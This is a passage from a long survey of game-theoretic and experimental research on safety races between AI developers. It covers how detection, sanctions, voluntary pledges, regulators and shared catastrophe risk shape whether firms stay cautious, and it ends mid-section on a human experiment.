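A cautious convention holds as long as an Unsafe firm earns less than the firms around it. Institutions can protect the convention by reducing that firm's earnings. Outsiders may expose the firm, rivals may slow it down, or cautious firms may agree to be careful only with one another. How well each measure works depends largely on whether firms care more about income during the race or about the final prize.

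### Detection

In the late regime, where only income along the way matters, a large Safe population resists a lone Unsafe firm if

b/2 − c > (1 − p_r)(1 − p_fo)·sb/(s + 1).

As before, p_fo is the chance that outsiders catch an Unsafe firm in a given round. The left side is what a Safe firm earns against another Safe firm, and the right side is what the Unsafe firm earns against a Safe one. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, this becomes 1 > 2.4(1 − p_r)(1 − p_fo). A lone Safe firm can invade an Unsafe population if

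(1 − p_fo)·b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c > (1 − p_r)(1 − p_fo²)·b/2.

Both conditions follow from the payoffs in Han and colleagues' original race. The table shows how large the disaster probability p_r must be for each to hold.

| Chance of detection per round | Safe resists a lone Unsafe firm | A lone Safe firm invades an Unsafe population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.58 | above 0.70 |
| 0.10 | above 0.54 | above 0.58 |
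| 0.25 | above 0.44 | above 0.36 |
| 0.40 | above 0.31 | above 0.07 |
| 0.50 | above 0.17 | at any risk |
| 0.60 | at any risk | at any risk |

Detection can therefore restore a safety convention as well as defend one. At a detection rate of one half, a lone Safe firm in an Unsafe population earns 1.8 per round, while the others earn at most 1.5, so firms can switch to Safe one at a time. In the early regime, by contrast, an Unsafe population could keep out a lone Safe firm at any p_r below 1.

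When detection is above about 15%, Safe and Unsafe firms can also coexist. With a detection rate of 0.5 and a p_r of 0.1, for example, the Unsafe share settles at about 15%, because Unsafe firms earn more than Safe ones below that share and less above it. An Unsafe minority can therefore survive indefinitely without taking over.

Much of this depends on where customers go when outsiders expose a firm. In the model, they all go to its rival. If they stopped using the product instead, then at a detection rate of 0.5 a Safe population would still resist invasion when p_r is above 0.17, but a lone Safe firm could invade an Unsafe population only when p_r is above 0.40. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as an open question.

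Having few firms made caution more fragile in the early regime, but it can help sustain caution here. Suppose one of five firms is Unsafe and the detection rate is 0.5. Each Safe firm averages 1.2 per round, because it sometimes gains the Unsafe firm's customers. The Unsafe firm averages 1.2(1 − p_r), which is lower whenever the risk p_r is above zero.

Detection has almost no effect in the early regime, because a firm that is caught loses a round of income but keeps its chance at the prize. With a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, catching the Unsafe firm in every round lowers the p_r needed to resist it only from 0.665 to 0.660. Han and colleagues found that when a caught firm also loses its income for many later rounds, the early regime doesn't change, while the late regime behaves as if outsiders caught every Unsafe firm in every round.

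Monitoring can also be excessive in these models. In the late regime with a detection rate of 0.5, Safe firms keep out Unsafe ones at any p_r above 0.17, even though firms would earn more if all were Unsafe until p_r reached 0.33. This comparison counts only the firms' earnings, so a government that also cared about harm to the public might want the extra caution.

A laggard with few customers has little income to lose if it is detected. Suppose it would hold a quarter of the market if Safe and a third if Unsafe. Its Safe income would be 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0, because the safety cost would equal its revenue. Its Unsafe income would average about 0.56 with a detection rate of 0.5 and a p_r of 0.17. Detection would deter this firm only if it were nearly certain, or if safety cost a small firm less than a large one.

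### Sanctions between developers

Speed decides the outcome in the early regime, so a sanction there has to slow the Unsafe firm down. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added a strategy that always plays Safe and sanctions any rival that played Unsafe in the previous round. The sanction slows both the rival and the firm that imposes it. The paper's examples include reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media and refusing to share knowledge or collaborate.

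Suppose first that both firms lose the same amount of speed, a. At s = 1.5 and a = 0.5, the Unsafe firm slows from 1.5 to 1, and the sanctioning firm from 1 to 0.5. The Unsafe firm still wins, but later. For a long race, their condition for the sanctioning strategy to be risk-dominant over Always Unsafe simplifies to

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2a).

With no sanction, the cut-off is the familiar 0.78. It falls to 0.60 at a = 1, when the sanctioning firm stops completely, and to 0.33 at a = 1.5, when neither firm can finish. The sanction then covers the entire dilemma zone. Han and colleagues point out that in ordinary social dilemmas, punishment promotes cooperation only if it harms the punisher much less than the offender. Here it can work even if it harms both equally.

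The same payoffs give the share of Unsafe firms above which carelessness spreads, assuming that every Safe firm imposes sanctions.

| Speed that each firm loses | p_r = 0.4 | p_r = 0.6 | p_r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any minority spreads | any minority spreads | 18% |
| 0.5 | any minority spreads | 25% | 47% |
| 1.0 | 31% | 50% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 53% | 63% | 69% |

The large improvement comes from the way the model averages payoffs over time. At a = 1, the Unsafe firm takes about 198 rounds to win instead of 67, so the prize is worth a third as much per round. A firm that cared only about winning, not about when, would ignore any equal sanction that still let it finish.

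Firms can also free-ride on others' willingness to sanction. While everyone is Safe, a firm that would never impose a sanction earns as much as one that would, so firms can drift towards never sanctioning. At p_r = 0.6 and a = 1, Unsafe behaviour can spread from a single firm once fewer than a quarter of the Safe firms are willing to sanction it. In the simulations, populations can cycle from Always Safe to Always Unsafe to the sanctioning strategy, and then back to Always Safe.

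A sanction that slows its user only a little is stronger, and sometimes too strong. If the sanctioning firm's speed falls by 0.3 and its rival's by 1.0, their speeds become 0.7 and 0.5, and the careful firm wins the race. Unsafe development then stops being advantageous even when the risk is low. At a risk of p_r = 0.1, firms would earn 35% more if all were Unsafe than if all were Safe, yet the sanctioning strategy takes over. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation because it suppresses fast development that would have left the firms better off.

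A sanction that slows both developers by the same amount can make the leader lose to a laggard. In the earlier example, a Safe leader had 100 steps left and an Unsafe laggard had 160, so the leader would finish after 100 rounds and the laggard after about 107. If the leader imposes a sanction that slows each of them by 0.2 steps per round, the leader needs about 125 rounds and the laggard about 123. The leader now loses because the sanction reduces its speed by a fifth but the laggard's by less than a seventh.

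Unlike pledges and bad publicity, sanctions can work against a developer that has signed nothing and doesn't care about its reputation. But they work only if its rivals have some way to slow it down. Refusing to share research won't slow a laggard that can copy published methods, and reporting it to the authorities works only if they will act.

### Rewards for careful rivals

Han and colleagues also let Safe firms speed up other Safe firms, for example by lending them staff or sharing knowledge. If a reward adds d to the recipient's speed and costs the giver a, the rewarding strategy is risk-dominant over Always Unsafe when

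p_r > 1 − (1 + d − a)/(3s).

This improves on ordinary caution only if d is greater than a. With s = 1.5, a = 1.5 and d = 3, the cut-off falls from 0.78 to 0.44. However, an Always Safe firm can accept the reward and give nothing in return, so rewarding firms remain rare in the simulations. They still help Safe firms recover by displacing Unsafe firms, and are then replaced by Always Safe firms.

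Sanctions usually reduce Unsafe behaviour more than rewards do in the dilemma zone, but rewards don't suppress risk-taking when the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when it's clear early on that the danger is high. A laggard has some reason to respond to a reward, since it wants faster progress. But the leader would be helping a competitor catch up, and the formula doesn't account for what the leader would lose by doing so.

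### Voluntary commitments

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han and colleagues let firms decide whether to be subject to sanctions. Before two firms race, each says whether it is willing to pledge to be Safe in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and it may carry a small cost. If a firm breaks its pledge, either its rival or an outside institution sanctions it, which slows it from the next round on. A rival that imposes the sanction bears some cost. A firm that never pledged faces no penalty for being Unsafe.

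Firms can follow five strategies.

| Strategy | Offers to pledge? | Conduct if both pledge | Conduct if there is no pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioning signer | yes | Safe, and sanctions a rival that cheats | Unsafe |
| Passive signer | yes | Safe, without sanctioning | Unsafe |
| Cheat | yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Independent Safe firm | no | – | Safe |
| Open refuser | no | – | Unsafe |

The last column matters most for a laggard that refuses to sign. Signers don't punish it, but they drop their own precautions when they race against it. In the early regime, two signers therefore earn 1/2 each, in units of B/W and leaving out the cost of pledging. A signer and a refuser are both Unsafe and earn q/2 each, where q = (1 − p_r)s as before. Two refusers also earn q/2 each. Signers thus earn more than refusers whenever q is below 1, or

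p_r > 1 − 1/s.

At s = 1.5, this means any p_r above 0.33, regardless of how many firms refuse, as long as at least two sign. Without pledges, an Unsafe share of 18% was enough to destroy the convention at p_r = 0.7. The pledge raises that invasion threshold to practically 100%, because refusers can no longer profit from other firms' caution.

The simulations broadly agree. Open refusers are most common when p_r is below about 0.33, so pledges don't suppress low-risk development. Sanctioning signers are most common in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and independent Safe firms are most common at higher levels of risk. At p_r = 0.6, pledges reduce Unsafe behaviour for most of the sanction strengths Han and colleagues tried. At 0.75 and 0.9, sanctions alone keep most firms Safe.

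Pledges need a penalty because some firms sign and then cheat. Against a signer that doesn't punish cheating, a cheat earns q, which is more than 1/2 if p_r is below 0.67. If the signer imposes a sanction that slows each firm by 1.0, the cheat earns only about (1 − p_r)/2. Some cheats survive in the simulations when sanctions are burdensome to impose. Penalties from an institution give similar results to penalties from rivals, and signers don't have to decide who will bear the burden of imposing them.

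Open refusal is harder to deal with, because signers can respond only by becoming Unsafe too. At p_r = 0.7, a race between an Unsafe firm and a Safe one has a 70% chance of a disaster. If both are Unsafe and their accidents are independent, the chance that at least one has a disaster is 91%. The threat to become Unsafe therefore protects the public only if it persuades firms to sign.

The model of pairwise pledges also assumes that a signer can be Safe in one race and Unsafe in another. That may be possible for a company with separate products, but not for five developers that each train one main model for the same market. If the four signers drop their precautions when the fifth refuses, one refusal leaves all five without precautions. If they stay Safe, the refuser earns q again, and the original invasion threshold applies. Han and colleagues studied only pledges between pairs and left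 pledges among larger groups to later work.

A laggard may also gain little by signing. If it pledges and both firms are Safe, the leader is certain to win. But if it refuses and the leader becomes Unsafe in response, there is a 21% chance at p_r = 0.7 that only the leader has a disaster, and the laggard might then inherit the prize. A pledge would probably have to offer such a firm something in return, such as a share of the leader's profits or access to its technology.

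### Regulators and auditors

A regulator with legal powers can act without the laggard's consent, but it needs an incentive to keep monitoring. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of private regulators that a government licenses and pays to oversee AI firms. A good regulator spends more on testing and catches Unsafe firms with some probability, while a poor one catches none. Firms see how good their regulator is before they decide whether to be Safe. When a regulator catches an Unsafe firm, it slows the firm down, in the main example to half the speed of a Safe firm.

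This kind of detection affects who wins the prize, so it works in the early regime. With s = 1.5 and a 60% detection rate, an Unsafe firm facing a Safe one escapes detection 40% of the time and then earns q. The other 60% of the time, it still has a one-in-three chance of the prize. Its average payoff is 0.6(1 − p_r) + 0.2, which is below 1/2 if p_r is above 0.5. Without the regulator, a cautious population could resist the Unsafe firm only if p_r were above 0.67.

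How the government pays regulators matters as much as how well they can detect carelessness. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator and taking the money back if it misses an Unsafe firm. If the government instead pays a bounty for each Unsafe firm caught, good regulators can't recover the cost of their tests, because firms behave well when they face a good regulator and leave it nobody to catch. Regulators then cut back, and firms become Unsafe again. Under the recommended scheme, if good testing costs 1 more per firm than poor testing, a payment of 1.2 is enough to make good regulators common in the dilemma zone. Some regulators still become complacent after a long period in which every firm is Safe.

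Real detection rates may be well below 60%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a given fault is therefore 32% in one audit and about 69% over three annual audits, though three years is a long time in a fast race. In the late-regime race, a 32% chance of detection per round would let a Safe population resist a lone Unsafe firm if p_r were above about 0.39.

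The same work describes a tipping point in the share of compliant firms, beyond which compliance spreads by itself, and recommends enforcing the rules against the most visible firms first. That might be the quickest way to reach the tipping point, but obscure laggards would face enforcement last. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), which models drug companies, finds that restoring compliance within a given time takes a somewhat larger incentive than maintaining it, because recovery is slow when hardly any firms comply. The paper suggests the same may be true of AI. An early sanction against one careless firm may therefore take fewer resources than a later campaign against many.

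Rules can also change how firms cut corners. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), a simulation of firms, consumers and a regulator, firms copy profitable ways of staying just inside the law. Regularly revising the rules reduced consumer harm only from 0.202 to 0.194 on the model's scale. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI whose system another firm adapts. A weak minimum standard can leave safety lower than no standard would, because the developer invests less and the final product just meets the minimum. Stronger standards can raise both safety and the firms' profits in the same model.

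### Users who check

Users may be able to discipline developers without a regulator. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models how the shares of Safe and Unsafe developers change alongside the shares of users who trust them, check them or avoid AI. Being Safe lowers a developer's payoff by c, and being Unsafe lowers it by a penalty v. Users who check a product stop using it once they find it's unsafe.

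If the penalty v is greater than the safety cost c, developers earn more by being Safe even when users trust them blindly. Otherwise, being Safe earns more only if some users check. In one example, each developer earns 4 per round from a user over an average of ten rounds, with a safety cost of 0.5 and a penalty of only 0.1. Under the model's payoffs, Safe developers still earn more than unsafe ones as long as at least 11% of users check and the rest always adopt.

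Whether users will check depends on how many developers are Unsafe. In the same example, checking every round is better for a user than blind trust only if the Unsafe share is above ε/0.72, where ε is the cost of a check. The threshold is 14% at ε = 0.1 and 69% at ε = 0.5, and at ε = 1 checking is never worthwhile. These figures help explain the simulations, which began with equal numbers of Safe and Unsafe developers. When ε was low, nearly all developers became Safe. At ε = 0.5 the population cycled between trust and carelessness, and at ε = 1 safety collapsed and users abandoned the technology.

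A small careless minority may escape scrutiny because of its size. But developers in this model don't compete with one another, so the minority can affect the majority only by changing how users behave. The model can't show a leader losing customers to a faster rival. In related work, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) lets users make their trust depend on a regulator's reputation, and *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds journalists and commentators who can investigate either developers or regulators.

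### A laggard under another government

Bova and colleagues assume that one government can compel every firm to accept a regulator. If a laggard answers to a different government, the regulator slows only the leaders. Customers can still refuse the laggard's products and rivals can withhold technology from it, but the regulator cannot penalize it, so the governments would have to agree on limits.

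*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. The agreement can hold if each country's benefit from it at least covers the cost of monitoring the other closely enough to make cheating unprofitable. Even then, a race between them is also an equilibrium. In the main example, growing computing power makes a secret advance faster, and the agreement becomes unsustainable after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The example rests on assumed payoffs, but it suggests that cheaper verification may do more to restrain a foreign laggard than heavier penalties at home.

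## Whether a leader speeds up or waits when its rival races

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a leader that plans by considering how a rival will respond, rather than one that copies its rivals based on what they have earned. The paper appeared in September 2026, soon after the head of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down.

### Two speeds and a safety threshold

At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The rate at which disasters happen, called the *hazard*, may grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm on the threshold can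 avoid all risk by *pacing*, or advancing at speed g.

A firm with capability A earns exp(αA − βA′) per unit of time when its rival has capability A′. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance equally. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

In this race, a firm is unsafe if it advances the technology faster than people learn how to make it safe. There is no finish line, and there are no tests to skip. Only the more capable firm creates danger, so a laggard adds none until it takes the lead.

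Suppose first that the hazard is λ at every distance above the threshold. Two firms that race together advance faster by 1 − g than two that pace together, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). In exchange, they face the hazard. They are better off pacing if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

A leader whose rival will race regardless has more to lose by slowing down. Its own profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)α, and it gets nothing back through β because its rival doesn't slow down too. It therefore slows down only if

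λ > (1 − g)α.

If the hazard grows with distance, the same cut-offs apply to the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard at which racing forever from the threshold would be worth the same as under the growing hazard.

The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In the *racing profile*, both firms always race. In the *pacing profile*, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader chooses its best response to that. When the firms are level on the threshold, both pace. The table shows when each pattern is an equilibrium.

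| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | below 0.5 | equilibrium | not an equilibrium |
| Between the cut-offs | 0.5 to 1 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | above 1 | not an equilibrium | equilibrium |

When the hazard is low, a firm on the threshold does better by racing than by pacing alongside its rival, so lasting restraint is impossible. When the hazard is high, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. At hazard levels between these two cut-offs, both firms would rather pace together, but each would race if it expected the other to, as in the stag hunt.

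Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### A laggard that races and a leader that waits

A laggard can race even in a cautious equilibrium, because catching up raises its profits without adding to the danger. Its racing also makes the leader more willing to wait, because the sooner the laggard catches up, the less the leader loses by waiting.

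A leader above the threshold may pause until either safety or the laggard catches up, or it may race a little further before pausing. Racing further can benefit the leader if the hazard grows gradually, because some extra capability just above the threshold adds little risk. If the hazard jumps straight to its full level, the leader either pauses immediately or races forever.

Waiting is worthwhile only if safety isn't too far behind. With r = 3, a constant hazard of 0.9 and the values in the table, two level firms pause if they are 0.05 above the threshold but race forever if they are 0.10 above it. The hazard is the same in both cases, but in the second the firms would face it for twice as long before safety caught up, so a slowdown that is profitable early can become unprofitable later.

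### After the laggard draws level

In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, between the cut-offs. The leader's capability is 0.20, which puts it on the threshold, and the laggard's is 0.10. If the leader paces, the laggard catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's payoff, relative to its initial rate of profit, depends on what happens next.

| After catching up, the laggard | Leader paces until then | Leader races throughout |
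|---|---|---|
| races forever | 0.3396 | 0.3448 |
| paces alongside the leader | 0.3699 | 0.3448 |

While the leader paces, its progress and its rival's cancel out, so its profits stay constant. This period is worth about 0.150 after discounting. The firms are then level, and the future is worth 0.4 if both pace or 0.345 if both race. Discounting over the waiting period multiplies either figure by 0.549, which gives the totals in the middle column. The leader therefore does better by pacing if it expects the laggard to pace later, and by racing if it doesn't.

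The laggard behaves the same way in both cases until it catches up, so the leader can't tell from its conduct which case it faces. If the leader slows down, it gains about 0.025 if the laggard paces after catching up and loses about 0.005 if it doesn't. By these figures, the leader should slow down if there is at least a 17% chance that the laggard will pace.

A bigger lead makes the leader harder to persuade to pace. If it is 0.2 ahead, the chance that the laggard will pace later has to be at least 48%. If it is more than about 0.29 ahead, racing forever is better for the leader than pacing from the start, even if the laggard is certain to pace later. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead made the leader more careful, because it only had to stay ahead until a single contest was over. In this model, the leader gains more at every moment by being further ahead, and it gives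 up that advantage if it waits. When the effective hazard is above 1, however, the leader slows down on the threshold however big its lead is.

Once the laggard draws level, the former leader can deter it from racing on by threatening to race too. The paper shows that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, two level firms can sustain permanent pacing whenever both would do better that way than by racing together. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and if either stops pacing, both race forever. As with the conditional strategies discussed earlier, this threat works only if each firm can see in time what the other is doing.

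### Hidden progress

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. In an extension, each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time L before deployment. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds, and the rival can't close that gap.

With a constant hazard and the same values as before (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5), the paper's formula gives the longest lag at which two firms can sustain pacing.

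| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low, firms race even when they can see everything, and if it is high enough, they can pace even when they see each other's progress very late. Between these levels, a firm may benefit from letting outsiders track its internal progress. The paper's example is evaluators from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, working inside a company.

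The extension assumes that a hidden model earns no profit and creates no danger until its release. This is doubtful for AI, because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and someone might steal the model. If hidden models were useful or dangerous, secret racing would bring those benefits or risks sooner, and the longest tolerable lag would change.

Publishing the research itself is a stronger form of openness. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers an ideal case in which every company immediately publishes all its findings about how to make AI more capable. No company can then get ahead, and each company's research brings the danger closer for all of them equally. In the model, the companies slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan notes that real publication comes late, leaves some findings out and helps foreign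 rivals.

### When a rival might never stop

Even a leader that can see its rival clearly may doubt that the rival will ever slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which preceded the same economists' *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models this problem. In the model, both firms advance at full speed until they stop, and they can't start again.

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational. There is a level of technology at which a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stayed frozen, and neither firm goes beyond it. A firm that stops there need not fear being left behind, because the other has no reason to continue alone. The argument also works for more than two firms.

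A firm has less reason to stop racing if its rival is slow to notice, because it loses ground in the meantime while the danger continues. In an example with r = 0.1, a hazard of 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if a rival takes more than 15 units of time on average to notice. Disaster is certain in that equilibrium, but the firms may still stop in others.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm may face a rival that never stops. To avoid disaster, two rational firms can both stop on a date they both expect, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news about the rival makes it safer to stop first. But it also means a firm loses less by racing past the expected date until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

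In the same example, if each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is rational, the outcome depends on the average delay before a firm notices that its rival has stopped.

| Average delay | What two rational firms can do |
|---|---|
| Longer than about 2.3 | stop together on an expected date, or race forever |
| About 0.6 to 2.3 | only race forever |
| Shorter than about 0.6 | stop first and expect a rational rival to follow |

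Somewhat better monitoring can therefore make matters worse when trust is low, although much better monitoring helps. An 8% chance can be enough only because the hazard in the example is so high that a firm that keeps racing is unlikely to survive for long. If the hazard were lower, a firm would give up more by stopping alone, and the firms would probably need more trust.

A reckless laggard's reputation may matter to a leader as much as its speed. If the laggard convinces others that it will never stop, they lose their reason to wait for it. In the middle range of hazards in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, this belief is enough to make a leader race, even while the laggard is still behind and has endangered nobody.

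### Whether shared danger restrains the leader

A leader's reason to be careful depends on how much its own choice changes the chance of disaster, so a shared disaster does not necessarily give it more reason than a private one.

Suppose that matching a racing laggard would add 1 to a leader's expected winnings, and that the leader would lose 10 in a disaster. If matching raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 20%, the leader's expected loss from disaster rises by 2, so it holds back. If the laggard has already created a 20% chance and matching raises it to 25%, the expected loss rises by only 0.5, so the leader matches. If the chance is 20% whatever the leader does, the leader matches no matter how large the disaster would be.

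In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader alone determines the danger while it is ahead, so it can remove the danger by staying at the threshold. Shared risk also helps the leader later, because a rival that catches up has its own profits to protect.

At the other extreme, Tan's *The Suicide Region* models a race between the United States and China in which both would suffer a catastrophe whichever of them caused it. The harm cancels out when each side compares racing with holding back, so even the prospect of enormous harm doesn't restrain them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more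 harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well try to win.

Stafford and colleagues found that shared risk can even encourage a leader to match a careless rival's speed, since the leader may hurry to finish before the rival causes a disaster. A leader is therefore more likely to stay cautious when most of the danger comes from its own work than when a laggard could cause the same disaster alone.

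### More than two developers

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, any number of firms divide their limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe if it does. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

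A new competitor can thus erode the leaders' caution by making every other firm less likely to be first. This can happen even if no one copies the newcomer and it is no less careful than the leaders and not close to winning.

Extra resources always bring AGI closer. When there are few firms, they can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because firms spend part of the resources on safety. Above the critical market size, extra resources raise the risk. The researchers therefore suggest that governments might do better to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain than to restrict everyone's computing power.

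Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes slow its rivals by credibly committing to be careful. Gan's model suggests that the effect may be modest. In its main example, three companies each devote half of their computing power to making AI more capable. They take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one company cuts this research almost to nothing, the other two reduce their share of computing power for it only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, compared with 6% if all three cut the research almost to nothing.

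Gan also works out when a small change by one company leads the others to move in the same direction. Let Π be the value of the prize for winning and B the value that each company keeps whether or not it wins. With N companies that start level, the others follow a small slowdown if

Π/B > N(N − 2).

If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up instead. The same formula implies that they match a small increase in speed only if the prize is large enough, and otherwise slow down slightly. A faster rival lowers their chance of winning, so falling behind loses them more of what they hope to earn, but each month they save improves their odds less. The first effect outweighs the second only when the prize makes up most of what they could earn.

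With two companies, each will speed up when the other does, however small the prize. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times what each company keeps whether it wins or loses, and with five, more than 15 times. In an industry of five similar developers, companies would therefore match a slightly faster rival only if they expected the winner to take nearly everything. The formula covers only small changes by companies that start level, so it is a poor guide to how they would respond to a distant laggard that abandons caution altogether.

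The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The example therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but it isn't evidence that real companies compete that strongly.

### Rushing a release or letting a rival go first

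The race to release a product may work differently from the race to develop one, because a rival's release provides information. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it first and release it later. If an unsafe product causes harm, its maker pays part of the cost and withdraws the product. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters.

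This invented example uses their assumptions. Each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. The firms use similar methods, so their products tend to be safe or unsafe together, and both are safe 72% of the time. A safe product earns 1 per period if it has the whole market, while an unsafe one costs its maker 5, or half that if the firms share the market. Tests reveal every fault, and the first firm to release keeps 70% of the market if both products are safe. The table shows what a firm earns on average over two periods.

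| Own choice | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Release now | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Each firm does best by doing what the other does. If the leader expects a laggard to test its product, the leader tests too. If the laggard is about to release an untested product, the leader does better by releasing immediately, although both would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues attribute this rush to a fear of missing out. Rushing becomes more likely as the advantage of going first grows and as the firms' products become more alike.

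But a careless rival can also make a leader more patient. Suppose the two products are certain to share any fault, testing can't reveal it, and the first firm to release keeps only 60% of the market. If the laggard releases now, the leader earns 0.32 by waiting and 0.30 by releasing at the same time. By waiting, the leader learns from the laggard's release whether its own product is safe, but the public is exposed to any fault in the laggard's product.

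Choi and colleagues find that as products become riskier, firms move from releasing too early to releasing too little, with each hoping to learn from the other. At high enough risk, neither releases in the first period, which is also what they would do if they planned jointly. These results assume that firms can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. If the first accident were irreversible and affected everyone, a leader would gain nothing by waiting to learn from it.

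### Disagreement about the danger

In most of these models, both firms know how dangerous the technology is. If they disagreed, the leader could abandon caution even if its own estimate were right. In the example with cut-offs of 0.5 and 1, suppose the leader knows that the hazard is 0.9, but the laggard believes it is 0.4. The laggard then thinks it will do better by racing than by pacing together, so it will keep racing after it draws level. A leader that knows what the laggard believes will expect this and start racing now. If the leader could convince the laggard that the hazard was above 0.5, pacing would become possible again. Sharing evidence of danger might therefore do more to keep the leader cautious than a promise to be careful would.

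Waiting is also harder when a leader has more rivals. A leader with four rivals may need all of them to slow down once they catch up. If each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is 41%.

The firms in these models also care only about their own profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if they counted harm to the rest of society as well. Owners who badly wanted to be first for reasons other than profit would make it harder, since they would lose more by letting a rival catch up.

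Finally, the safety threshold in the model rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. A real leader that slowed down could move some staff and computing power to safety research. If it shared the results, the threshold would rise faster, and both firms would have a shorter wait. The model leaves out this benefit, so it may understate how often a leader would wait.

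## Experimental races played by people and by language models

The results of the models described so far follow from an assumed rule for how developers choose, such as copying whoever earns more or predicting a rival's reply. An experiment can test how people actually choose. Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people play the short race described earlier, in which one extra Unsafe round gains half a step, which can be enough to win the whole prize.

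The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them at random. Each person played a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The prize was £2, the same as the fixed fee for taking part. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, and each person ran only one race. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. It leaves out the first round, when players had nothing to react to.

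### Private risk had little effect

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's taste for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to affect how often that person played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

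| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices by people | Unsafe choices in the evolutionary model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 1.9% |

People behaved almost identically at 60% and 90%, although in the model's reference case nearly everyone switches to Safe between the two. This reduced their earnings at 90%, where two players who each chose Unsafe at random 56% of the time would average just under 30 each, about half of the 59 that two Safe players would each earn.

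The cut-offs for p_r in the evolutionary models therefore poorly predict what people do when they first face a risk. Those models describe populations that have had time to see which strategies work best, whereas each participant ran a single race and found out only at the end whether a setback had occurred. AI developers that have not yet seen a disaster may be in a similar position.

People played Unsafe more often at 10% than at the higher levels. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in a regression that allows for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and the influence of paired players on each other. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and its members differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

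### Answering a rival's unsafe move

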